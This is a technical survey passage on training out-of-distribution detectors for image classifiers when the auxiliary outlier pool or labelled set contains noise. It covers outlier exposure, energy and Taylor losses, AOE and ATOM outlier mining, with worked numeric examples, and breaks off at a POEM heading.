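# Training out-of-distribution detectors on noisy web-scraped data

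## Out-of-distribution detection and the two kinds of noise in scraped data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned. An image classifier with the classes "cat" and "dog" assigns one of those two labels to any picture, even one of an airplane. A detector works alongside the classifier and rejects the airplane before anyone acts on the label. Images that belong to the known classes and come from the same source as the training images are in-distribution (ID). Many detectors learn from a large pool of extra unlabelled images meant to represent unknown classes. These pools usually come from the web or from the logs of a running system, and some of their images show cats and dogs. Since 2018 researchers have worked out how those images affect a detector and how to train a good one despite them.

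"Unfamiliar" here means unfamiliar in content. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers into one detector, distinguishes semantic shift, where a new class appears, from covariate shift, where a known class appears in different lighting, style or quality. Only semantic shift makes an input OOD, so the classifier should still label a badly lit cat as a cat. Many test sets differ from the training data in both ways, which makes their images easier to detect as OOD.

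### Why a network is confident about things it has never seen

For each of its K classes a neural classifier computes a number called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

No entry in that list stands for "none of these", and training rewards the network only for telling the known classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network that separates cars from trucks. If a dog shares the features the network uses to recognize trucks, the network may confidently label it a truck, because nothing in training required it to learn how dogs differ from vehicles. They ran a similar test on a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. A standard detector using that network's internal features distinguished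 dogs from the known classes barely better than chance.

The softmax makes the problem worse because the exponential grows so fast that a small increase in a logit can change the probabilities a lot. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91%.

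*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) also proves that the problem is built into the most common kind of network. ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number, it ends up in a region that stretches to infinity, where the largest logit exceeds the others by an ever larger margin, so the confidence tends to 100%. The theorem does not directly cover real images, because pixel values are bounded, but the paper's experiments do. In them, a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, had a mean confidence of 0.949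 on its own test images and still 0.80 on photographs of house numbers.

### Turning a score into a detector

The gap between 0.949 and 0.80 is small, but a detector can use it. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the confidence, although misleading as a probability, tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on correctly classified ID inputs. Their detector computes the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the K probabilities, and rejects the input if this maximum is below a threshold.

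Suppose a three-class network gives a photograph the logits 8, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and horse. The exponentials are about 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, so the maximum softmax probability is 2,981 / 2,991, or 0.997. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector accepts the photograph as ID. A second photograph gets the logits 4, −2 and −3. Each logit is 4 lower, but the maximum softmax probability is the same because it depends only on the differences between logits. The detector accepts this photograph too, although the network responded to it much more weakly.

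The energy score keeps the information that the softmax throws away. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T · log Σ_i exp(f_i(x) / T)

where T is a constant, here set to 1. Low energy marks familiar inputs, so in practice the detector thresholds the negative energy, which is high for ID images. For the first photograph the negative energy is log 2,991, or about 8.0, and for the second it is about 4.0. A threshold of 6 separates them. Liu and colleagues show a real pair that behaves the same way: a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

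### FPR95 and AUROC

Raising the threshold makes a detector reject more OOD images, but also more ID images. To compare detectors on equal terms, researchers usually set each threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then report the percentage of OOD inputs it also accepts. This percentage, which should be low, is called FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, where "positive" means ID.

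Take twenty ID test images with these scores, in order:

0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.89, 0.87, 0.85, 0.82, 0.78, 0.71, 0.64, 0.41

and ten OOD images with these:

0.91, 0.88, 0.75, 0.66, 0.60, 0.55, 0.52, 0.47, 0.38, 0.30

Nineteen is 95% of the twenty ID images, so the threshold is the nineteenth-highest ID score, 0.64. Four of the ten OOD images score at least 0.64 (0.91, 0.88, 0.75 and 0.66), which makes FPR95 40%.

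The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The two lists form 200 pairs, each with one ID and one OOD image. The ID image scores higher in 175 of them, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the few hardest ID images, so it can move very differently from AUROC. If a single ID score changes from 0.64 to 0.50, the threshold drops to 0.50 and seven OOD images pass. FPR95 rises from 40% to 70%, while AUROC falls only to 86%.

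Published results show the same thing. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on six OOD test sets. Replacing the softmax score with the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and the AUROC fell on images of textures. Larger networks still have the problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, and scores computed from the logits had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

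### Why detectors train on extra images, and where the images come from

A better scoring formula can't add to what the network has already learned. To measure how much performance the standard scores miss, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the network's internal features for both ID and OOD images. Ordinary detectors don't have access to OOD images, and the classifier consistently beat the best of the standard scores. Part of the gap came from features that are irrelevant to the distinction, and identifying the relevant ones required OOD examples.

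Auxiliary data supplies such examples. Outlier exposure (OE), the best-known way of using them, trains the classifier to spread its probability almost evenly over the classes for pool images. Liu and colleagues instead trained their network to give pool images high energy, and the average FPR95 fell from 33.01% to 3.32%. So much work relies on a pool because it can bring gains of this size.

They also depend on which outliers the pool holds. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, plus a third class, "unknown", made of cups and skyscrapers. It then correctly flagged bottles and cans as unknown but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. A pool is *matched* if its outliers come from the same source as the OOD images the detector will later be given, and *mismatched* otherwise. Some papers call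 these cases stationary and non-stationary.

Web scraping is the older way to fill a pool. Liu and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a web-scraped collection, after removing every image also in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (a sister set with a hundred classes). Finding every other photograph of a cat among millions of unlabelled images is much harder than removing known copies. Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, assume that a clean pool is impractical to build.

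The second source is the stream of unlabelled inputs that a deployed classifier receives, which its operator can keep. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) call this *wild data* in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*. It costs almost nothing to collect, needs no annotation, and often matches what the detector will face more closely than any data collected in advance. It inevitably mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because the classifier keeps receiving the classes it was built to recognise.

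Experiments mostly imitate this stream. For example, Fukuda and Aizawa set aside 25,000 CIFAR training images and blended them with web images in fixed proportions. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for plant disease classifiers, builds its wild pool from held-out plant photographs and unrelated ImageNet images, and assumes a half-and-half mixture. Blending by hand lets researchers control the proportions exactly, but it gives little evidence of the proportions a real deployment would produce.

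### Two faults that are easy to confuse

"Noise" in scraped data can mean problems in the pool or in the labelled training set. The table shows the possibilities for a cat-and-dog classifier.

| Where the image sits | What it shows | Effect on training | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary pool | A cat | Cats count as unknown | ID image in the pool |
| Labelled set, under "dog" | A cat | A known image gets the wrong class | Class-label noise, or closed-set noise |
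| Labelled set, under "cat" | A zoo map | An unknown image counts as known | Foreign image, or open-set noise |

An in-distribution image in the pool makes the detector more likely to reject inputs that it should accept. A foreign image in the labelled set has the opposite effect, because the network learns to be confident about something outside its classes. A method built to handle one of these faults may not help with the other.

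The terms closed-set and open-set, and the example of a stray zoo map in a training set of cat and jasmine pictures, come from *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2018). Open-set noise is likely whenever someone enters a keyword into a search engine and labels every result with it. *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data* (2021) reports on a hand-sorted random sample from 50 classes of WebVision, a web-crawled image set. In that sample, images from outside the known classes clearly outnumbered images that carried the label of another known class. The paper calls the second kind "in-distribution noise", which is confusing because the term could also describe cat pictures in the pool.

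Wrong labels are common too. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tests detectors on classifiers trained with unreliable labels and lists the error rates of several data sets. When crowd workers relabelled CIFAR-10, between 9% and 40% of the labels were wrong, depending on how their answers were combined. Clothing1M was scraped from shopping websites, and 38% of the labels were wrong in the part of it for which correct labels also exist.

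### The OOD share and the Huber contamination model

Work on mixed pools needs a number for how mixed the pool is. The usual one is the OOD share, written π: the fraction of pool images that are truly OOD. The remaining 1 − π are ID. Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe the pool with the Huber contamination model, which comes from robust statistics:

P_wild = (1 − π) · P_in + π · P_out, with 0 < π ≤ 1

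P_in is the distribution of ID images and P_out that of the outliers. Each pool image is, in effect, drawn from P_out with probability π and from P_in otherwise. The detector is trained on these images without labels for which distribution each came from. Later work on wild data, including Du's *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) and *LoD* (2025), keeps the same setting.

In a pool of 10,000 images, π = 0.1 means 1,000 true outliers and 9,000 ID images (give or take about 30, if the draws are independent). Suppose we clean this pool with the detector from the worked example, which accepts 95% of ID images and 40% of OOD images. It rejects 450 ID images and 600 outliers, so 43% of the images it picks out as probable outliers are ID. With π = 0.5, the same detector rejects 250 ID images and 3,000 outliers, so only about 8% of the images it picks out are ID.

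The model simplifies by assuming that the ID images in the pool follow exactly the same distribution as the labelled ones, with the same style and class balance. This assumption is reasonable when a researcher splits CIFAR-10 in two, and roughly right for the logs of a stable system. It is doubtful for a web scrape, where images of cats may be cartoons or advertisements.

The terminology is also confusing, because "contamination" refers to opposite shares in different papers. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) calls π "the proportion of contamination", treating the outliers as the contaminant. For Fukuda and Aizawa, the ID images contaminate the pool, but they call π, which is still the share of clean outliers, the "noise ratio", so a higher noise ratio means a cleaner pool. In the neighbouring field of anomaly detection, *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated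 Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses "contamination ratio" for the share of anomalies hidden in training data that is supposed to be normal, which is closer to foreign images in the labelled set than to anything in the pool. A pool of 10,000 images with "10% contamination" may therefore hold 1,000 true outliers or 9,000, depending on the paper's definition.

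## Outlier exposure from 2018 and what ID images in the pool do to it

Most training methods for mixed pools build on one loss function. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second term to the ordinary classification loss:

L = E_in[ −log p_y(x) ] + λ · E_pool[ −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x) ]

Here p_k(x) is the probability the network assigns to class k for image x. The first term rewards a high probability for the correct class y. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution over the K classes and the network's prediction, and it is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K. "Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" sets the weight λ to 0.5 for images.

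A ten-class network might give a pool photograph of a bridge a probability of 0.46 for "ship" and 0.06 for each of the other classes. The second term is then 2.61, and its minimum is log 10, or 2.30. The term's gradient with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − 1/K, which is 0.36 for "ship" and −0.04 for each of the others, so a training step lowers the "ship" logit and raises the rest. After enough steps, the network's top confidence on bridges is close to 0.10, and almost any threshold rejects them.

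Hendrycks and colleagues first trained each classifier normally, then fine-tuned it with this loss for ten epochs (passes through the labelled data). Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. AUROC is safer to compare with later papers than FPR95, because Hendrycks and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of ID inputs a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the outliers, while later papers swap the roles of ID inputs and outliers.

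Detection also improved on kinds of outlier that the pool lacked. For example, a house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs got better at rejecting emojis. But the pool had to contain real and varied outliers. Outliers made by adding noise to ID images did not help, because the network memorised the noise pattern. For a CIFAR-10 network, a pool of thirty CIFAR-100 classes worked much better than a pool of ten, but adding more classes helped little. The size of the pool mattered less, since 50,000 web images worked almost as well as the much larger sample in the main experiments.

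Detection also improved significantly in the text experiments when Hendrycks and colleagues processed the pool to look more like the ID text, since otherwise the network could separate the two by superficial cues. However, the closer a scraped pool is to the known classes, the more likely it is to contain them.

In 2020 Liu and colleagues replaced the second term with one that acts on the energy score:

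L_energy = E_in[ max(0, E(x) − m_in)² ] + E_pool[ max(0, m_out − E(x))² ]

The loss penalises a labelled image if its energy is above m_in, and a pool image if its energy is below m_out. Since ID images should have low energy, m_in has to be the lower margin. (The paper assigns the candidate values, −3 to −7 and −15 to −27, to the wrong margins.) With the same pool and training settings, outlier exposure had an average FPR95 of 8.53% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.32% for the energy version. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 47.55% and 58.10%.

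### The pools and how their makers cleaned them

Both papers used 80 Million Tiny Images for their CIFAR networks. This dataset holds 79.3 million pictures of 32 by 32 pixels each. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were drawn from it, as *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) notes, so any cat pictures left in the pool are very similar to those in the labelled set. This is roughly the situation the Huber model describes.

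Both teams removed the CIFAR images themselves, which takes out at most 120,000 pictures and leaves all the other cats, ships and trucks in the collection. These remaining images are probably a small share of the collection, because it covers tens of thousands of nouns, but neither paper gives a count.

80 Million Tiny Images is no longer officially available. A 2020 audit, Prabhu and Birhane's *Large image datasets*, identified noun classes with offensive names, and the creators took the data offline, apologised and asked other researchers to delete their copies, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. They ruled out putting it back in a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels*. They withdrew the collection instead of cleaning it partly because the images are so small that people can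 struggle to recognise what they show, according to the explanation reproduced in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020). This would also make it hard to search the pool by eye for leftover cats. Copies still circulate, and the documentation for pytorch-ood, a widely used software library, describes the collection as a frequent choice of auxiliary data (*Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages*).

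Many later papers use a smaller extract called 300K Random Images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich say in their paper's code repository, *outlier exposure*, that they removed images from the CIFAR classes, images from the classes of two scenery collections that often serve as OOD test sets, and images with divisive metadata. Removing whole classes is much more thorough than removing known copies, but they don't explain in the repository how they found the images or how many they missed. Fukuda and Aizawa use this extract as their clean pool, so "π = 1.0" in their results means only that they mixed in no CIFAR images and isn't a measurement of the pool itself.

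ImageNet images come with class names, so researchers can also build a pool by leaving out the classes whose names match ID classes. Tiny ImageNet-597, a common pool for CIFAR networks, consists of 597 classes chosen this way. Matching names still lets some ID content through. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a king penguin as an outlier for CIFAR-10, although "bird" is one of CIFAR-10's classes. Many ImageNet pictures also contain objects from several classes, as Li and colleagues point out, so a picture labelled "park bench" may well show a dog. These cases show that some overlap remains, but they don't measure how much.

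### The best possible prediction on an ID image

What should a perfectly trained network do with a contaminated pool? Suppose the pool follows the Huber model and no image could come from both the ID and the OOD distribution. An ID image x then appears in both terms of the outlier exposure loss. In the first it comes with its label. In the second, with weight λ(1−π), it comes with an even spread over the classes as its target. Write P(k|x) for the true probability that x belongs to class k. The two contributions add up to

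−Σ_k [ P(k|x) + λ(1−π)/K ] · log p_k(x)

A sum of the form −Σ a_k log p_k, where the p_k must add up to one, is smallest when each p_k equals a_k divided by the total of all the a's. Here the total is 1 + λ(1−π), so the best prediction is

p_k(x) = ( P(k|x) + λ(1−π)/K ) / ( 1 + λ(1−π) )

An outlier appears only in the second term, so the best prediction for it is 1/K for every class. With K = 10 and λ = 0.5, the top confidence is as follows.

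| OOD share π | ID image with a certain label | ID image with two equally likely labels | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

Contamination does surprisingly little harm here. It multiplies the distance between the top confidence and 0.10 by the same factor for every ID image (0.69 at π = 0.1), so the order of the images doesn't change. The order of the classes doesn't change either, so accuracy stays the same. AUROC and FPR95 are also the same as with a clean pool, because they depend only on the order of the scores. The only problem is with fixed thresholds, because a threshold of 0.9 carried over from a clean pool would reject every ID image at π = 0.1.

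The energy loss behaves in much the same way. The labelled set pulls an ID image's energy towards m_in, and the pool pulls it towards m_out with weight 1−π. These balance at (m_in + (1−π)·m_out) / (2−π). The classification term doesn't shift this point, because adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, ID images settle at about −21.4 when π = 0.9 and −14.5 when π = 0.1, while outliers stay at −5 or above.

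### Why real detectors do worse

Trained networks perform much worse than this. When only 5% of the pool was OOD, Fukuda and Aizawa's CIFAR-100 network had an average FPR95 of 82.28% after outlier exposure, worse than the 74.67% of a network trained without a pool.

One reason is that the derivation treats each ID image as if it appeared repeatedly in both sets, in the right proportions. Real training data is finite, and each photograph is usually in only one set. A large network can memorise which set each photograph belongs to, and learn to give high-confidence predictions for the labelled cats and low-confidence predictions for the cats in the pool. The score of a new cat then depends on which of these training cats it resembles. The average score may still be reasonably good, but the scores are more spread out, and the low ones raise FPR95.

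The cats in the pool also dominate early training. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the network gives a cat photograph from the pool a probability of 0.9991 for "cat" and 0.0001 for each other class. The outlier exposure term is 8.29 for this image, compared with 2.61 for the bridge, and the gradient on the top logit is 0.90, compared with 0.36. At π = 0.1 there are nine cats to every bridge, so their combined gradient is more than twenty times as large as the bridge's.

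Fukuda and Aizawa found this pattern in real data. In a network trained only on CIFAR-10, the term tended to be larger for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images than for 10,000 images from the 300K extract. After outlier exposure with π = 0.1, it was low for both the ID images and the outliers in the pool, which means the network had flattened its predictions on both. Their histograms cover only pool images, and the same histogram for the labelled images would help show how far the network had memorised the two sets and how far it had averaged over them.

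When the ID and outlier distributions overlap, ID images in the pool can also make the detector rank images in the wrong order, which more data wouldn't fix. If a certain kind of image is r times as common among the outliers as among the ID images, λ(1−π) in the formula becomes λ(1−π+πr). For example, blurry vehicles might be either trucks, a known class, or tractors, an unknown one, with r = 4. With a clean pool, their top confidence is 0.40, which is below the 0.50 of an ID image with two equally likely labels. At π = 0.1, the blurry vehicles score 0.65 and the ambiguous ID image scores 0.38, so the detector rejects a definite ID image before a probable outlier.

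The derivation also relies on the labelled set to preserve predictions for the known classes, which works only for ID images that look like labelled ones. If a web pool contains cartoon cats and the labelled set has only photographs, the first term does not offset the second for a cartoon cat, and the best prediction is 0.10 for every class, the same as for an outlier.

### Taylor outlier exposure: a loss that levels off

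If confident ID images pull too hard, one remedy is to leave them in the pool and weaken the pull. Fukuda and Aizawa do this by changing the logarithm in the outlier exposure term. Around p = 1 it has the Taylor series

−log p = (1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …

and they keep only the first t terms. (The paper prints n! where the series has n. That must be a slip, because with factorials everything after about the tenth term would be negligible, and their results change with t well beyond that.) The idea comes from work on wrong class labels, where a truncated loss keeps mislabelled images from dominating.

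The full logarithm grows without limit as p approaches zero, while the truncated series reaches at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, or about 3.6 for t = 20. More importantly, truncation changes the gradient. Each class now contributes in proportion to 1 − (1−p)^t, which is close to one when p is much larger than 1/t and close to zero when p is much smaller. The loss therefore barely pushes up the probabilities of very unlikely classes.

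With t = 20, the gradient on the top logit drops from 0.90 to about 0.002 for the pool photograph of the cat. For the bridge, which is an outlier, it drops only from 0.36 to 0.24, so the bridge keeps two-thirds of its influence.

This also explains how the best order t depends on the data. Using one OOD test set, Fukuda and Aizawa found that t = 20 worked best for CIFAR-10 at π = 0.1 and t = 30 at π = 0.5, where fewer ID images need suppressing. CIFAR-100 did best with t = 300, the largest value they tried. A prediction spread evenly over 100 classes gives each class a probability of 0.01, where the factor is 0.18 for t = 20 but 0.95 for t = 300, so a low order would have suppressed the outliers along with the ID images.

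In the main experiments they fine-tuned for 50 epochs and scored every method with the energy score. On CIFAR-10 at π = 0.05, their method's average FPR95 was 11.38%, against 28.06% for plain outlier exposure. At π = 0.5 the rates were 5.22% and 6.63%, and at π = 1.0 they were nearly equal. The method also had a lower FPR95 than WOODS, the constrained training method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, in eleven of twelve settings.

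The CIFAR-100 results are harder to interpret. At π = 0.05, the truncated loss again gave a large improvement, from 82.28% to 61.29%. But it also did better at π = 1.0, where no CIFAR images were mixed in, with 41.48% compared to 50.14%. The experiments don't show whether this is because the supposedly clean pool contains images similar to those in CIFAR-100 or because the loss helps for a reason unrelated to contamination.

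The method recognises ID images only by the network's confidence, so an outlier that the network confidently mistakes for a known class, such as a dog classified as a truck, gets the same negligible gradient as a real truck, even though such outliers are the most useful for training. Fukuda and Aizawa saw a similar problem when they combined their loss with DivOE, a technique that synthesises difficult outliers. With half the pool OOD, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 45.48% to 47.64%, and they suspect that the truncated loss was discounting the hard examples. Conversely, an ID image that the network classifies with low confidence keeps most of its harmful effect on training. The order t also needs tuning on a validation set in which someone has already separated ID images from outliers, which is work the method is meant to avoid.

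### AOE: softer targets for outliers

AOE, short for Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure, keeps the logarithm and changes the target. Wan and colleagues object that an even spread ignores how outliers relate to the known classes. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, and a network that has to treat both classes alike must unlearn that. They replace the even spread with a flattened copy of the network's own prediction, the softmax of the logits divided by a temperature T:

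q_T = softmax( f(x) / T )

Suppose the logits for a school bus are 4 for truck, 2 for dog and 0 for cat. The ordinary softmax gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With T = 2, the target becomes 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which is less confident, though truck still has the highest probability. As T grows, the target approaches the uniform distribution used in ordinary outlier exposure.

The network learns T during training, within the range 1 to 10. The pool part of the loss moves q_T towards a uniform distribution and the network's prediction towards q_T. Wan and colleagues either update T and the network together or alternate between them. In their runs, T converged to between 1.5 and 2 and then declined slowly.

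Their theoretical argument is weaker than their results. They derive an upper bound on the gap between average ID and average OOD confidence, and argue that flattening the predictions too much lowers this bound. Lowering an upper bound doesn't show that the gap itself shrinks, and the proof puts several terms into a remainder of unspecified size. Spreading probability evenly across the classes already gives an outlier the lowest possible maximum softmax probability, so if softer targets help, it is presumably because the network then generalises better to unseen images.

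On ResNet-18 networks, with Tiny ImageNet-597 as the pool, joint training cut CIFAR-10's FPR95 from 19.84% to 17.44% on OOD images similar to the known classes and from 13.13% to 10.62% on more distant ones. For CIFAR-100, FPR95 hardly changed on similar images (30.73% to 30.09%) but fell from 54.82% to 46.12% on distant ones. The CIFAR-100 gain on distant images was much smaller with a WideResNet (36.30% to 35.04%). Random soft labels, which carry no information about how classes are related, lowered the ResNet-18 figure to 50.19%, more than half of the improvement from joint training. On distant images for CIFAR-10, however, random labels did no better than uniform ones, so the relations between classes may explain some of the improvement.

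In theory, the softer target could help with a contaminated pool. When the network treats T as fixed, the gradient is the difference between its prediction and q_T. With T = 2, the gradient on the top logit is 0.08 for the confident cat, instead of 0.90 with the uniform target, and 0.22 for the bridge, instead of 0.36. The cat's gradient is smaller but still lowers the network's confidence, because the target is always flatter than the current prediction. None of the main experiments in *AOE* mixes ID images into the pool, so how much the softer target would help is unknown.

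### The cost to accuracy on shifted images

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at recognising known classes under covariate shift, for example when a cat is badly lit. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using Tiny ImageNet-597 as the pool and an outlier weight of 0.5, and averaged the results over three runs. They measured accuracy on shifted images of the same classes from STL-10 (without its monkeys, which CIFAR-10 lacks), CINIC-10, and CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions such as blur, fog and JPEG compression. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% across these sets, although it improved detection on most of the OOD test sets.

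Li and colleagues also report a significant drop in accuracy on ordinary test images, but others found a much smaller drop or none. In Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27% with fine-tuning, but fell to 4.26% when they used the pool from the start of training. Wan and colleagues used the same network and pool as Li and colleagues, and found that accuracy fell from 95.06% to 94.63%. A developer who checks only the standard test set could easily miss the larger loss on shifted images.

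Li and colleagues blame the training itself, which teaches the network to be uncertain about a large and varied set of inputs. The choice of pool may have made the problem worse. Tiny ImageNet-597 comes from ImageNet, as do STL-10 and much of CINIC-10, so the network could have learned to treat anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet picture as out-of-distribution, whatever it showed. That can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10-C contains only distorted CIFAR-10 images.

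## Outlier mining from 2020 and the risk of selecting ID images

Outlier exposure draws images from the pool at random, and the network soon learns nothing more from most of them. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network this way and scored 400,000 web images after every ten epochs. The network soon scored most of them as almost certain outliers.

Their network has K + 1 outputs, with the extra one for "unknown". The loss for a pool image is −log p_{K+1}, and its gradient on the extra logit has size 1 − p_{K+1}. If the network gives a brick wall a probability of 0.99 for "unknown", the gradient is 0.01. If it largely classifies a tractor as a truck and gives "unknown" a probability of only 0.20, the gradient is 0.80, as large as that from eighty brick walls. With the energy loss, an outlier whose energy is already above the margin contributes no gradient. Outlier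 mining therefore selects pool images near the boundary between known and unknown.

### ATOM: sort the pool and start partway down

ATOM (Adversarial Training with informative Outlier Mining) repeats five steps in every epoch:

1. Draw N = 400,000 images from the pool at random.
2. Compute p_{K+1} for each one with the current network. This is its OOD score.
3. Sort the images from the lowest score to the highest, so that the hardest come first.
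4. Skip the first qN images and keep the next n = 100,000.
5. Train on these and the labelled images.

For example, with q = 0.125, ATOM skips the 50,000 hardest images. It also makes tiny changes to the pool images in half of each batch to lower their OOD scores, so that the detector learns to resist such attacks.

The main result was resistance to attack. When Chen and colleagues perturbed the OOD test images, outlier exposure's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.66% to 99.94%, while ATOM's rose from 1.69% to 20.55%. Mining also helped on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-100, using mined outliers instead of random pool images lowered FPR95 from 51.50% to 32.30% under the same adversarial training.

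The best starting point depended on the data. These are the average FPR95 values on unperturbed images, with 80 Million Tiny Images as the pool:

| Starting point q | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 2.24% | 44.38% |
| 0.125 | 1.30% | 1.69% | 26.91% |
| 0.25 | 1.36% | 2.34% | 32.43% |
| 0.5 | 2.11% | 4.03% | 32.30% |
| 0.75 | 2.91% | 5.35% | 38.56% |

For house numbers, which Chen and colleagues treat as absent from the pool, training on the hardest images worked best. For the two CIFAR sets, which come from the same collection as the pool, it was better to skip some of the hardest images. They attribute the difference to near-duplicates of ID images among the hardest images. The results fit this explanation, but they ran each experiment only once and did not count the ID images selected at each value of q.

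They chose q by its average performance on ordinary and perturbed validation images. This gave q = 0.5 for CIFAR-100, although q = 0.125 was better on ordinary test images.

With another pool, ImageNet-RC, q = 0 was best for all three data sets. The pool contains random 32 by 32 pixel crops of ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64. Some of its classes overlap with CIFAR's, but Chen and colleagues argue that a crop will rarely show the object. They don't report how many crops do, and a quarter of a dog photograph may well still show a dog. The crops may instead be easy to tell from CIFAR images because they are framed differently.

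### Why the hardest images are often ID images

A perfect detector would give any ID images the lowest OOD scores in the pool. Searching for the most ID-like outliers therefore also selects these images, which shouldn't be in the pool.

Take a pool of 10,000 images with an OOD share of π = 0.95, and suppose the current detector scores them as follows.

| OOD score | ID images | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
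| Below 0.01 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 310 | 90 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 75 | 400 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 20 | 1,500 |
| Above 0.9 | 5 | 7,500 |

This detector is good, accepting 95% of the ID images and only 5.3% of the outliers at a threshold of 0.5. But ID images make up 90 of the 100 hardest images and only 5% of the pool. Each of those 90 has a gradient above 0.99, so training on them strongly pushes the network towards classifying known classes as unknown. A better detector would make the selection worse, because even fewer outliers would score below 0.01.

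ATOM's quantile reduces the number of ID images selected. With q = 0.05, ATOM skips the first 500 images, 400 of which are ID. It selects the next 100 from the third row, where about 16% are ID, so the selection contains about 84 outliers instead of 10. The drawback is that ATOM also skips the 100 hardest outliers.

The right q depends on the OOD share, which is usually unknown. If the same detector scores a pool with π = 0.5, the first row contains 900 ID images and about 5 outliers. Skipping 500 images then leaves a selection that is about 99% ID, and q has to be about 0.41 to get past the first two rows. Setting q too high also makes detection worse. In *POEM*, Ming, Fan and Li (2022) used ImageNet-RC to test ATOM's selection without the adversarial part. Raising q from 0 to 0.125 increased FPR95 from 4.38% to 7.21% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.96% to 23.06% on CIFAR-100.

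### What ATOM's Gaussian analysis assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that mining can work on a pool with ID images in it, using a simplified model. ID images are points from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ² in each of d dimensions, and the detector is a ball that accepts every point inside it. The pool is a mixture:

P_pool = ν · P_useful + (1 − 2ν) · P_easy + ν · P_in

The useful outliers lie on a sphere around μ, and the easy outliers come from a much wider Gaussian. The ID share ν is small and equals the share of useful outliers. The OOD share is π = 1 − ν.

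The method first estimates the centre of the ball from labelled data. It keeps only the pool points whose distance from this centre falls within an interval [a, b], then adjusts the centre so that as few of the kept points as possible lie close to it. This works because in high dimensions nearly all points of a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its mean. With σ = 1 and d = 10,000, that distance is about 100, give or take 0.7. If the useful outliers are at a distance of 110, an interval from 105 to 115 keeps them and excludes nearly every ID point. The detector then needs fewer labelled images, on the order of d/γ⁴ instead of d/γ², where γ measures the margin between ID data and outliers.

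The proof depends on an empty gap between the ID images and the useful outliers, which real data rarely has. For example, some tractors look more like trucks than some trucks do. The proof also shows that suitable values of a and b exist, but not how to find them. Its assumption of a small ID share matters less, because a fixed distance interval removes almost all ID points however many there are. But the algorithm in the experiments skips a fixed fraction of the images, so its results depend a great deal on the ID share.

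### POEM: sampling possible boundaries

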